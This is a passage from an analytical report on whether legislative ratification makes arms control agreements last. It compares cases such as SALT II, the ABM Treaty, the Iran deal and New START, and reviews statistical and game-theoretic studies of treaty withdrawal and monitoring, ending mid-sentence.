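The agreement survived more because it requires little of either side than because of its form. A launch notification protects the sender as well as the recipient by helping to prevent false alarms like the one in 1995, when Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. It also reveals little, since early-warning satellites would detect the launch within minutes anyway. New START's inspections, by contrast, would have brought American officers onto Russian bases in wartime.

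Two further agreements from 2000 support this explanation, because they also bypassed the Senate but required much more. One provided for a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. The other would have extended notifications to many more kinds of missile and to space rockets. Neither operated, which Alberque and colleagues blame on disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes. They conclude more generally that modest, clearly defined notification agreements last, while broad and intrusive systems often fail.

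Two other modest agreements are still in force. One is the 1972 agreement on preventing incidents at sea, which the two navies run largely by themselves. The other is a 1989 agreement on announcing major exercises with strategic bombers, which also requires twelve months' notice of termination (U.S. Department of Defense, 1989).

In one case Russia may have taken a binding promise more seriously than a non-binding one, though reciprocity explains its behavior at least as well. Russia also sent launch notifications under the Hague Code of Conduct, a non-binding arrangement among more than a hundred states. It stopped in 2008 but kept sending them under the binding 1988 agreement. Both sides were sending notifications under the 1988 agreement, while the United States began sending its own under the Code only in 2010. Russia complained when it stopped that the United States was not complying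 with the Code.

### SALT II and the CTBT

SALT II and the CTBT were both signed but never entered into force. President Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the Soviet Union did not ratify it either. Carter and then Reagan nevertheless promised to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

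Keeping this promise required the United States to dismantle ageing Poseidon submarines so that it stayed under the limit as it fitted more B-52 bombers with cruise missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. The Soviet Union seems to have adjusted its forces to the treaty as well. In a May 1986 statement (Reagan Library, 1986), Reagan complained that Soviet forces had grown to within a few launchers of two of SALT II's ceilings, which were 820 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles and 1,200 launchers for such missiles in total.

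Reagan meant this as a criticism of ceilings he considered too high. But a force that grows to a ceiling and stops there appears to be held back by it, as Russia's did when it declared 1,549 warheads under New START. Soviet missile warheads, which SALT II did not cap, rose over the same years from about 7,000 to more than 9,000. In the US government's view, the Soviet Union did not keep to every limit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) lists an excessive total of missiles and bombers among the American complaints.

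In the same 1986 statement, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on SALT II or on the SALT I Interim Agreement, which both sides had kept observing after it expired in 1977. He mainly blamed Soviet violations, including the encryption of missile test data and a forbidden new missile, the SS-25. The Soviet Union said the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of an older missile. The two sides relied only on national technical means for verification, so they had no inspections that might have settled the dispute.

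Reagan also pointed out that SALT II "was never ratified, would have expired if it had been ratified". He could not have said that of a ratified treaty still in force, so the lack of ratification made leaving easier to justify. Still, the United States stayed within the limits until the 131st B-52 with cruise missiles entered service that November, six months after the statement. SALT II's exit clause would have required the same six months' notice if the treaty had been in force. Reagan said he hoped the Soviet Union would use the time to change course. He also promised not to deploy more missiles and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union did.

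In his diary that November, Reagan described SALT II as a treaty that both countries had agreed to observe although neither had ratified it (quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). Russia ratified the CTBT but the United States did not, so the CTBT, unlike SALT II, allows a comparison between a country that ratified and one that did not. The Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, but every administration since has kept the American moratorium on nuclear testing, and Russia says it has kept its own.

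In 2009, before Russia revoked its ratification of the CTBT, a congressional commission wrote that Russia was apparently conducting low-yield tests, according to the Lieber Institute article. On the public evidence, Russia has behaved no better than the United States, which never ratified the treaty.

American forces exceeded SALT II's limits in 1986, although the treaty's legal status had not changed. Russia revoked its CTBT ratification in 2023 but is not known to have changed its testing practice. The most likely reason for the difference is that the testing moratorium is easier to keep. Each new American submarine or bomber made it harder to stay within SALT II's limits. The moratorium requires two countries that have already carried out hundreds of tests to go without further data, and each expects the other to resume testing if it does.

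START II had more legislative support than SALT II but much less effect. The Senate approved it in 1996 and the Russian parliament in 2000. However, Russia's law of ratification, translated in the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, barred the exchange of ratification instruments until the United States had also ratified a 1997 protocol and several agreements connected with the ABM Treaty, which it never did. The law also named an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as grounds for Russia to leave START II. The day after that withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II.

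Ratification let the Russian parliament make one treaty depend on another. If the United States left the ABM Treaty, it would lose a ban it had long wanted on Russia's multiple-warhead land-based missiles. This gave the United States another reason to stay, but President George W. Bush withdrew anyway.

The 1991 initiatives removed thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from service without ratification. Gorbachev answered Bush's announcement within eight days. Both governments had reasons to want the weapons withdrawn, because the Soviet Union was breaking up and the American weapons in Europe were losing their targets. But the initiatives provided for no inspections, and American officials have since accused Russia of keeping some of the weapons it promised to eliminate. The charge is hard to prove or disprove without a declared baseline.

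### The ABM Treaty and the Iran deal

At first sight, comparing the ABM Treaty with the Iran deal suggests that ratification helps agreements last. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2, and it lasted almost thirty years. Congress never approved the Iran deal, and the United States carried it out for a little over two years.

They ended in much the same way, though. A new president decided that the agreement no longer suited the United States and left on his own authority. Bush announced the withdrawal on 13 December 2001. The diplomatic note, reprinted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, called relations with Russia "cooperative rather than adversarial" and did not accuse it of any violation. The note cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and groups as the extraordinary events that justified leaving. The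 exit clause required Bush to state a reason but let him judge whether it was sufficient.

The six months' notice did have some value. Putin called the decision a mistake in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), but said it had not come as a surprise and did not threaten Russia's security. The two governments used the interval to finish the Moscow Treaty, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. They signed it in May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended. They could do so because neither saw the withdrawal as a step towards attack, which a notice clause cannot ensure.

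The Iran deal had no notice period. President Trump ended American participation on 8 May 2018, and the White House said he had directed his administration to begin restoring sanctions immediately. It said the deal had failed to protect American security and had, at best, delayed Iran's ability to pursue nuclear weapons. Until the withdrawal, international inspectors had reported that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

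The Obama administration had not expected the Iran deal's legal form to matter much. *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment* (Weybrecht, 2015) quotes a letter in which the State Department argued that the deal's success would depend on its verification and on the American capacity to restore sanctions, not on whether it was binding. Both safeguards worked as intended, but they were meant to guard against Iranian cheating, and the letter did not address the possibility that the United States would leave while Iran was complying.

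Ratification might have made the American exit from the Iran deal harder, but it was not a realistic prospect. Weybrecht explains that Obama lacked the support in Congress to make the deal binding on later presidents, so he designed it to work without that support. In 2015, Republican candidates were promising to repudiate it. The ABM Treaty had broad American support, which helps explain both why it won a Senate vote and why it lasted. The Iran deal had neither the support nor the vote, so the ABM Treaty's 27 additional years cannot be credited to ratification. Still, Iran could tell from the deal's unratified form how weak the American commitment was.

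Later events also suggest that a binding agreement can't be relied on to preserve inspections. Iran must give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) access under a separate, binding safeguards agreement that has been in force since 1974. But it has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). In November 2026 it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of further attack (Naharnet, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Russia made a similar argument in 2023, citing Ukrainian strikes on its bases. Governments appear to stop admitting inspectors when they think inspection will help someone attack them, whatever form the obligation takes.

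### How the choice of cases can mislead

In these cases, legal form affected how governments left agreements more than whether they left. Ratified treaties came with notice periods and written reasons, though the unratified 1988 agreement also has a notice period. The burden of compliance better explains how long an agreement lasted. But it is easy to argue in a circle by treating an agreement's survival as proof that it suited both parties, then using their interests to explain its survival. The explanation is strongest for SALT II and the 1988 agreement, where the burdens were visible before anyone knew the outcome.

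Verification does not seem to have kept governments in arms agreements. New START, the CFE treaty and the Iran deal had intrusive inspections, and each lost a major party. The ABM Treaty relied on satellites and lasted longer than any of them. Negotiators ask for inspections when a limit is hard to check from a distance, and such limits are probably harder to sustain with or without inspections, so these cases don't show that inspections shorten an agreement's life.

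Comparing legal forms has the same problem. Governments tend to use treaties for limits on their most important weapons, as the Senate demanded when it approved New START. The unratified group therefore includes many agreements that few governments would bother to leave, which makes ratification look weaker than it is. The two-thirds vote creates a bias in the other direction, because an agreement that can win it already has the broad support that would help it last. Eleven cases are too few to show which bias is larger.

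The cases in the table are also less independent than they look. Reagan gave up SALT II and the Interim Agreement in one statement, and Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty led Russia to abandon START II. The first Trump administration left the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and Open Skies within about thirty months. A different result in one or two American elections might have changed much of the table. The table also omits agreements that were never carried out, such as the one for an early-warning centre in Moscow, and many of those would never have gone to the Senate.

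The sceptics claim that ratification does little to hold a rival power, by which they mean Russia or China. The largest problem for this claim is that the United States was the first to leave six of the eight agreements that ended. The Iran deal is the clearest example. Iran's parliament had voted to let its government carry out the deal, and it was the United States, where Congress had not approved the deal, that left. That case bears on whether Senate approval would restrain an American president. This matters a good deal to America's rivals, but it is a different question from whether ratification restrains them.

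The evidence from Russia alone is limited and mixed. Moscow stopped implementing the CFE treaty and, if the American accusation is right, secretly violated the INF Treaty, both of which it had ratified. It also stopped sending notifications under the non-binding Hague Code. The agreement it has kept longest without interruption is binding but did not require ratification.

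## Statistical studies and survey experiments on leaving agreements

Eleven arms agreements are too few to separate the effect of ratification from that of their other differences. Some researchers have therefore compared thousands of agreements, on subjects ranging from extradition to food aid. The largest comparison found that American treaties last longer than American executive agreements, which is the best statistical evidence that ratification matters. But that comparison may well overstate the difference, and its method would have missed Russia's suspension of New START.

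### Nyarko's comparison of treaties and executive agreements

The State Department publishes an annual list of the international agreements in force for the United States. Nyarko (*Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, 2019) followed 7,966 agreements that appeared on the list between 1982 and 2012, and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off it. About 5 per cent were treaties in the American sense, which Nyarko identified by their Senate document numbers. The rest were executive agreements, most of which presidents conclude under authority Congress granted in advance.

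One agreement in five ended during the period, after 7.3 years on average. That average is a poor guide to how long agreements last, because it leaves out the four in five that were still in force. An agreement from 2010 that was still in force in 2012, for example, had lasted two years but might last another fifty. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to handle the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. It estimates the hazard, the chance that an agreement still in force will end in a given year. The 2010 agreement counts as two years in which it did not end.

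Nyarko's main model has this form:

hazard at age t = h₀(t) × e^(βT + controls)

The baseline hazard h₀(t) can rise or fall as agreements age. T is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, so a negative β means treaties are less likely to end. The controls include the president who signed the agreement, its subject, the partner country and the president's strength in the Senate. They are needed because presidents don't choose between the two forms at random. For example, 94 per cent of extradition agreements were treaties, and if extradition agreements happen to last a long time, treaties will look durable for that reason alone. Nyarko found that treaties lasted significantly longer whichever controls the model included.

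In the working paper behind the article, Nyarko illustrates the size of the effect with a typical agreement from 1982, giving it a 50 per cent chance of having ended by 2012 if it was an executive agreement and 15 per cent if it was a treaty. These figures appear to be cumulative hazards (roughly, the yearly risks added up) rather than probabilities. The standard formula for converting a cumulative hazard H into a probability, 1 − e^(−H), turns 0.5 into 39 per cent and 0.15 into 14 per cent. The paper also gives a second pair of figures, 40 and 14 per cent, which are probably close to the real chances. Either way, the executive agreement was about three times as likely to end.

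The "typical" agreement in this illustration is a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. Only about 1 per cent of defence agreements were treaties, so the estimate for a defence treaty comes mostly from treaties on other subjects. Nyarko puts arms limitation in a category of its own, but the model estimates a single effect of treaty form for all subjects. Applying the result to New START therefore assumes that ratification has the same effect on agreements limiting nuclear missiles as on tax and extradition agreements.

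### The costly Senate vote as a signal

Nyarko's preferred explanation comes from the political scientist Lisa Martin. Winning two-thirds of the Senate takes time and political favours, and between 1982 and 2012 it always required votes from the other party. A president who expects to abandon an agreement has little reason to make that effort, so the partner can take the choice of a treaty as a sign that the president is serious.

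On this account, the Senate vote reveals a commitment that already exists. Sending an agreement to the Senate would not make a weakly committed president keep it. A law requiring Senate approval for every agreement would remove the signal, because presidents would have to seek approval however committed they were.

If Martin is right, the gap in durability between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate and a treaty is hardest to get approved. Nyarko tests this in the working paper. When Senate support was low, a treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27 per cent of an executive agreement's (β = −1.315), compared with about 31 per cent when support was high (β = −1.171). The difference is in the predicted direction but small, and Nyarko calls the evidence preliminary because no president in the period had enough support to make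 approval easy.

Nyarko also suggests that treaties could signal commitment even if they were no harder to make than executive agreements. Children treat a "pinky swear" as more serious than an ordinary promise, and a child who always keeps pinky swears has a reason to continue. Presidents may likewise benefit from reserving treaties for their most serious promises.

Executive agreements that Congress approves after seeing the negotiated text may last about as long as treaties, according to Cohen's (2019) summary of the published article in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*. Those that presidents conclude under authority granted in advance end sooner. A simple majority in both houses might therefore make an agreement as durable as a two-thirds vote in the Senate does. But few agreements have had this kind of approval, and most of those concerned trade.

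The signalling theory also does little to explain whether ratification binds Russia, because it describes a signal that the American president sends to a treaty partner. Russia's parliament follows the president's lead, so Putin can win a vote there easily, and the vote reveals little about his intentions. Senate approval could still reassure Moscow that the United States will keep its side of an agreement.

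Moscow does not seem to have sought such reassurance in two earlier arms control agreements. Nyarko cites SALT II and the 2002 Moscow Treaty as cases in which a partner insisted on a treaty, but Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, checked the history and disagrees. The Senate, not the Soviet Union, forced the change from an executive agreement to a treaty for SALT II. In 2002 the Bush administration proposed parallel non-binding pledges and Russia held out for binding commitments, but it was again American senators who demanded a treaty. In both cases Moscow seems to have cared about the content and binding force of the promise, not about whether the Senate had voted on it.

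### Agreements that were meant to end

Nyarko's method treats every agreement that leaves the list alike, whether a government broke it, the parties replaced it or it expired. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that this is a serious flaw, because many agreements are designed to end, and one that ends after serving its purpose has not failed.

Food aid is one of Koremenos's examples. Under a 1954 law, the United States sold surplus crops to poorer countries through short executive agreements. It concluded four with Taiwan in about a decade, changing the goods and quantities each time. In a dataset like Nyarko's, each would count as a failure when it ended, even though the cooperation continued.

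A fixed term can also make cooperation possible. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 divided the export market into national quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to expand. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. The members had renegotiated them three times by 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. Koremenos expects governments to prefer fixed terms whenever they can't predict how the gains from an agreement will change.

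To test this, Koremenos used a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's public register of treaties. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed term, and both differences were statistically significant. So fixed terms probably make executive agreements look less reliable than they are.

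A hypothetical calculation shows how large this bias could be. Suppose that treaties and executive agreements are equally reliable, and that half a per cent of each kind breaks down every year. After 30 years, 14 per cent of each will have ended. Now suppose that 30 per cent of the executive agreements, but none of the treaties, also have fixed terms that expire during those years. About 40 per cent of the executive agreements will then have ended (the 30 per cent that expired, plus 14 per cent of the other 70). These totals of 14 and 40 per cent are almost exactly the probabilities in Nyarko's working paper, although the calculation assumes no difference in reliability.

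The real bias is probably smaller, because some treaties also have fixed terms, as New START did, and because Nyarko controls for subject, so the model largely compares food-aid agreements with other agricultural agreements. Koremenos did not rerun Nyarko's analysis with intended duration added, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain. A better test would count only agreements that a government abandoned before they were due to end.

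Nyarko defends counting expiry by arguing that a party that doubts the other's reliability may insist on an early end date. Swaine, replying to Nyarko, accepts that this happens but points out that nobody knows how often, or which party's reliability was in doubt. The State Department's list also doesn't record who ended an agreement. An agreement drops off the list whether the United States or a foreign government left it, although only a US exit reflects on American reliability. An agreement can also stay on the list for decades after the parties have stopped observing it.

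Both errors would affect New START. Its suspension and expiry came after Nyarko's data end, but its predecessor, START I, expired within the period, on 5 December 2009. Nyarko's source duly recorded START I as no longer in force, although the two countries signed New START four months later. Applied to the events of the past few years, the same method would give these results:

| Event | How Nyarko's method would record it |
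|---|---|
| Russia suspends New START, February 2023 | No change, because the treaty was still in force |
| Russia revokes its CTBT ratification, November 2023 | Nothing, because the CTBT never entered into force |
| New START expires on schedule, February 2026 | A treaty that failed |
| The 1988 agreement on missile launches continues | An executive agreement that survived |

The method would miss the breach and count the scheduled expiry as the failure. Koremenos, who names superpower arms control as an example of agreements with fixed terms, would not count New START's expiry as a failure in itself. But that reasoning fits START I, which had a successor, better than New START, which has none. Cooperation lapsed in 2026, even though the treaty ended on the date its negotiators had allowed for.

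An agreement's long life is also weak evidence of a strong commitment. Koremenos observes that the United States has ratified several human rights treaties that have no end date but require little change in its behaviour, and argues that the short-term coffee agreements required more. The 1988 launch agreement has similarly lasted because each side gives up little by keeping it.

Even without these problems, Nyarko's result would be an average over thirty years of mostly routine American diplomacy. It covers only agreements the United States joined and does not isolate the partner's decisions. A treaty could be three times as durable as an executive agreement in ordinary years but no more durable when one party is fighting a war against a country the other is arming. Researchers would have to compare the two forms during such crises to find out, but the United States has made few arms control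 agreements of either kind with a rival.

### What leaving a treaty costs

A state might keep an agreement because leaving would make other governments less willing to deal with it. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, measured this effect for multilateral treaties and found that it is modest. After a state withdraws, the treaty's other members ratify 7 to 8 per cent fewer treaties with it. States outside the treaty do not change their behaviour.

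Schmidt's data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties in the United Nations Treaty Series between 1945 and 2010. States left one of these treaties unilaterally 572 times, meaning that the others remained bound. Because one exit can encourage others, Schmidt studied only the 222 cases in which a state was the first to go. For each, the study counts how many treaties that the leaver already belonged to were then ratified by the members it had left behind, and compares the change with that among similar non-members:

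effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Subtracting the non-members' change removes trends that affect everyone, such as a general decline in treaty-making. The members' ratifications fell by 7.9 per cent relative to the non-members' over seven years. For an average treaty with 25 remaining members, Schmidt calculates that the members together ratified treaties with the leaver 29 fewer times than the 368 expected in that period, or a little more than one fewer per member.

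Worsening relations could cause both the withdrawal and the later drop in cooperation. Schmidt tested this by pretending that each withdrawal happened two years earlier, and found no significant fall in cooperation before the real date. The result is reasonably convincing for ordinary cases, where relations were stable before the withdrawal. But Russia's relations with the West had collapsed a year before it suspended New START, so any extra damage from the suspension would be hard to detect.

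The penalty was larger when a major power left. Withdrawals from security and economic treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects, much more than withdrawals from environmental and human rights treaties did. But only 9 of the 222 cases involved security treaties, so the evidence for this spillover comes mainly from economic agreements.

Because there were few security cases, Schmidt examined France's 1966 withdrawal from the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. President Lyndon Johnson ordered American officials not to retaliate, but some American and West German officials still pressed for harsher terms in the negotiations that followed. NATO members ratified fewer agreements with France for several years, but the number returned to its earlier level by 1972. By contrast, the Soviet ambassador in Paris said that the Soviet Union would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression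 treaty with France.

If the same pattern holds for Russia, states outside New START, including China, would have no particular reason to punish it for the suspension. The United States was the only other party to the treaty, and it had already cut back cooperation with Russia because of the war in Ukraine. The threat of losing a few future treaties with Washington would then have been a weak deterrent in February 2023.

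Schmidt's method would count neither Russia's suspension of New START nor its revocation of CTBT ratification. It excludes two-party treaties because it is often unclear from the records which side ended them. It also counts only formal withdrawals, so it misses states that stop complying without giving notice. The CTBT revocation is also excluded because the treaty did not yet bind any state. Russia's formal withdrawal from the CFE treaty in 2023 would fit the definition much better. Schmidt expects that omitting breaches without formal withdrawal makes the estimated penalty for leaving too low. That seems right, since a sudden breach of an arms treaty should cause more anger than a lawful exit from a minor convention.

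The study covered only ratified treaties, so the 7.9 per cent figure applies only to leaving those. There is no comparable figure for executive agreements or political commitments. If leaving an unratified agreement damages relations just as much, ratification does not add to the deterrent against leaving.

In a later article, *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law*, Schmidt (2024) argues that withdrawal can also push the remaining members to reform the treaty so that cooperation continues. New START had only two parties, so the United States had nobody left to reform it with. An AI agreement with several members might survive one departure more easily, unless the departing state was the one whose restraint the others most needed.

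Other research concerns why states leave international organisations. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas examined 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014 and concluded that geopolitics was the main driver. Their 2025 book, cited in a United Nations University brief (2026), describes exit in its subtitle as "Costly Negotiation for Institutional Change". Russia's suspension was partly a negotiation of this kind, since Putin attached conditions to returning. He wanted arms control to take account of British and French nuclear weapons, which concerned the scope of the limits, but he also wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine. The members of an organisation can change its rules to keep a dissatisfied state, but no amendment to New START could have met the demand about Ukraine.

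### Public opinion and broken commitments

Ratification could also restrain a government if its public disapproves more strongly when leaders break a promise that the legislature has approved. Surveys can test such ideas by randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of the same decision, so that any consistent difference in their answers must come from the wording.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) used four US surveys in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*. Americans' views of international cooperation tended to divide along party lines, and respondents were more likely to favour leaving an organisation when the survey presented the exit as serving the national interest. A withdrawal, and the way it was described, also affected which candidates people preferred. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that a politician can announce a withdrawal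 to win votes, although a large share of Americans still valued staying in imperfect organisations.

This weakens the case for relying on public disapproval. A leader who can describe an exit as good for the country may gain support by leaving, and Russia's government described its suspension as a response to an enemy seeking its "strategic defeat". Supporters seem easiest to persuade. Arias concludes in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* that an American withdrawal announcement mainly influences the president's own supporters and leaves public support elsewhere largely intact.

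These surveys concern withdrawal from organisations and the reasons leaders give for it, so they don't isolate the effect of ratification. An experiment could do so by telling half the respondents that the legislature had ratified an arms agreement and the other half that the government had only signed it. All respondents would then read that their government had stopped complying, and the researchers would compare how many in each group disapproved. A version with a wartime scenario could show whether any difference disappeared when respondents thought the other side was helping an enemy.

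All four surveys were also American, and their results may not hold in an authoritarian state. Russians might not give a pollster their honest opinion of a wartime decision by Putin. Even if many privately objected to breaking a ratified treaty, they would have few ways to punish him for it.

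## Models of when a state leaves an agreement

No court or police force can make a great power keep an arms agreement, and the statistics and surveys give little reason to rely on third countries or voters to do so. The parties have to enforce the agreement themselves. Such an agreement lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning each side would rather keep it than leave, given how it expects the other to respond.

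Rivals usually enforce an agreement by threatening to retaliate. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each expects to lose its own if it shoots one down. The threat works only if both governments care enough about the future and can see what the other is doing. None of this depends on whether a legislature ratified the agreement. Legal form could still matter if it makes the consequences of leaving worse, or if accepting a demanding form shows that a government intends to stay.

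Fearon also argues that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, because those terms matter more. They may delay cooperation while they hold out for a better deal. The terms of exit therefore affect whether rivals reach an agreement, as well as how long they keep it.

### Exit clauses, escape clauses and fixed terms

A state that uses a treaty's exit clause acts publicly and lawfully, whereas many breaches are secret. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005) argues that this protects the departing state. Because it has not broken the treaty, the other parties have no legal right to retaliate by breaking it themselves, and its reputation suffers less. The notice period also gives the other parties time to offer new terms. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, so lawful exit is an infrequent but ordinary part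 of diplomacy.

Negotiators can get states to join a treaty more readily, and to promise more, by making it easy to leave if it proves a bad bargain. But an easy exit also tempts states to leave whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this will rely on the treaty less.

A government can also signal that it intends to stay by accepting a strict exit clause, because a government that expects to leave has more reason to refuse one. It can send the same signal with an executive agreement. However, a strict exit clause works as a signal only if governments expect it to bind them, and Helfer found that some states leave under enough pressure even when they have no legal right to. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause, and rejoined within a few years.

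An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend some of its obligations without leaving the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modelled such clauses for trade agreements, where a government may face sudden pressure to protect an industry. They found that an escape clause makes cooperation more durable if using it carries a penalty. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too high, they abandon the agreement when the pressure becomes severe.

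New START had an escape clause that let a party exempt facilities from inspection without giving anything up in return, and Russia used it to exempt all its facilities at once. Rosendorff and Milner's model suggests that negotiators should have made the clause burdensome to use, for instance by requiring extra inspections once an exemption ended.

A penalty for halting inspections might not have kept them going, because in the model a state accepts the penalty voluntarily to preserve its standing as a cooperator. But it would have tested Russia's assurance that it was fully committed to the treaty, because a government that meant to resume inspections would have had a reason to accept the penalty.

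Rosendorff and Milner note that escape clauses seem less common in arms control than in trade, and suggest this is because governments face less domestic uncertainty about weapons than about imports. The risk of a lasting military advantage is probably a better explanation. A government can restore the earlier position by lifting a temporary tariff, but a state that builds missiles during a six-month escape still has them when it returns to the agreement.

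Negotiators can also plan for uncertainty by giving an agreement a fixed term. In the random sample described in Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement has an end date, as do more than 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. A fixed term lets states learn how an agreement works before they renegotiate it. However, in the model from her earlier *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), this advantage shrinks if outside events affect the results so much that the parties can't tell what the agreement itself has done.

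The Non-Proliferation Treaty is Koremenos's main case. *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts that Italy objected to a permanent treaty, and that its delegate, Roberto Caracciolo, warned against imprisoning future generations in an "iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed fixed terms that would renew automatically unless a state gave six months' notice. The negotiators settled on an initial 25 years, and in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

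Unless both rivals expect to renew a fixed-term agreement, the threat of retaliation weakens as the end date approaches, because each side has less of the other's promised restraint left to lose. When Russia suspended New START, the treaty had three years left and no talks on a successor were under way.

### Monitoring that reassures one side and exposes the other

Monitoring can help deter cheating, because a state can retaliate only against violations it detects. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring can also prevent an agreement, because inspectors who check for forbidden weapons may learn other things that would help their government win a war.

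In their model, one state could build new weapons, and its rival could respond with an arms race or an attack. Under an agreement the rival offers the state better terms in return for restraint, and withdraws them if it detects cheating. Leaving out the small discount for delay, the state does not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period's effort produces the weapons, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the agreement creates by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward. G is what the state gains by having the new weapons instead of being caught without them, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

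As an invented example, let S be 10, G be 50 and k be 1. If each period's effort has a 10 per cent chance of success, monitoring must detect a third of unsuccessful efforts. If the chance is 20 per cent, it must detect seven-eighths. A state that can build weapons quickly therefore has to accept much closer inspection before its rival can trust it.

An agreement needs enough monitoring to reassure each side that the other is complying. But if inspections also reveal other information of military value, too much monitoring would make the rival better off attacking or arming than keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call the need for enough monitoring the transparency requirement and the need to limit it the security requirement. If the least monitoring that would reassure one side exceeds the most that is safe for the other, no agreement is possible, even though both would be better off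 with one.

Iraq in the 1990s is their clearest example. The office that concealed Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so inspectors had to examine the people who protected him. The United States was meanwhile trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger of inspections to the regime. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

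The great powers could limit battleships between the world wars without inspections because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow its progress. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would reveal its shortages, or what its naval minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

The negotiators of the INF Treaty reduced the risk that inspections would expose secrets by redesigning the inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself because they would expose its secrets. It later proposed access to one missile factory, with a sensor at the exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals had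 exaggerated the danger.

These cases show that governments take the trade-off seriously, but not how often it prevents an agreement. The three arms races Coe and Vaynman chose are important, accounting for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they are not a random sample. Also, a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can blame the inspections.

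### Russia's complaint about its bomber bases

Putin relied on this trade-off when he announced the suspension of New START. He said NATO specialists had helped equip the drones Ukraine used against Russia's strategic bomber bases. He called it a "theatre of the absurd" that NATO now wanted Russia to admit inspectors, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia suspends participation in New START Treaty* (2023).

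The suspension resembles a move in Coe and Vaynman's model, in which a state that fears how its rival will use inspectors' information can openly end the monitoring before it starts to arm. The state gives up the chance to cheat secretly, but its rival can no longer attack or arm while the state is exposed.

Russia took the first of these steps by ending the monitoring, but on the available evidence it did not take the next, a large build-up. This left something close to a "closed deal", Coe and Vaynman's term for an agreement that each side checks with its own satellites and spies. They expect a closed deal to last when such monitoring is good enough to remove the temptation to cheat. The State Department was confident that it would have seen a large build-up, which suggests that American monitoring came close to that standard.

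The timing fits Putin's explanation less well. Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection in August 2022, complaining about visas and flights, and Ukraine's first known drone strikes on the bomber bases at Engels and Dyagilevo came that December. The strikes could explain why Russia would not readmit inspectors in 2023, but not why it first kept them out, unless it already feared such attacks and did not say so.

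The danger of Ukrainian drone attacks on a few bases also cannot explain why Russia stopped declaring even the totals for its forces. A total like the one the United States published in May 2023 would not have helped Ukraine target those bases.

Inspecting a bomber base would probably have revealed less than searching Saddam's palaces, because satellites already show where the bases are and which aircraft stand in the open. Inspectors might still have noticed air defences or damage from earlier strikes.

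The evidence about motives is also weaker than for Iraq. Researchers have public statements but no captured recordings of Putin's meetings, and a government that wanted to use the treaty as leverage would have made the same complaint. Fear of exposure is a plausible reason for refusing inspections of bomber bases during the war, but it does not explain the rest of the suspension. Still, the Iraqi case is a reason not to treat Russia's refusal as proof that it was hiding a violation.

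### An inequality for open exit

A simple inequality shows how notice, response time and legal form might affect a state's decision to leave. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from the studies above. A state leaves openly if

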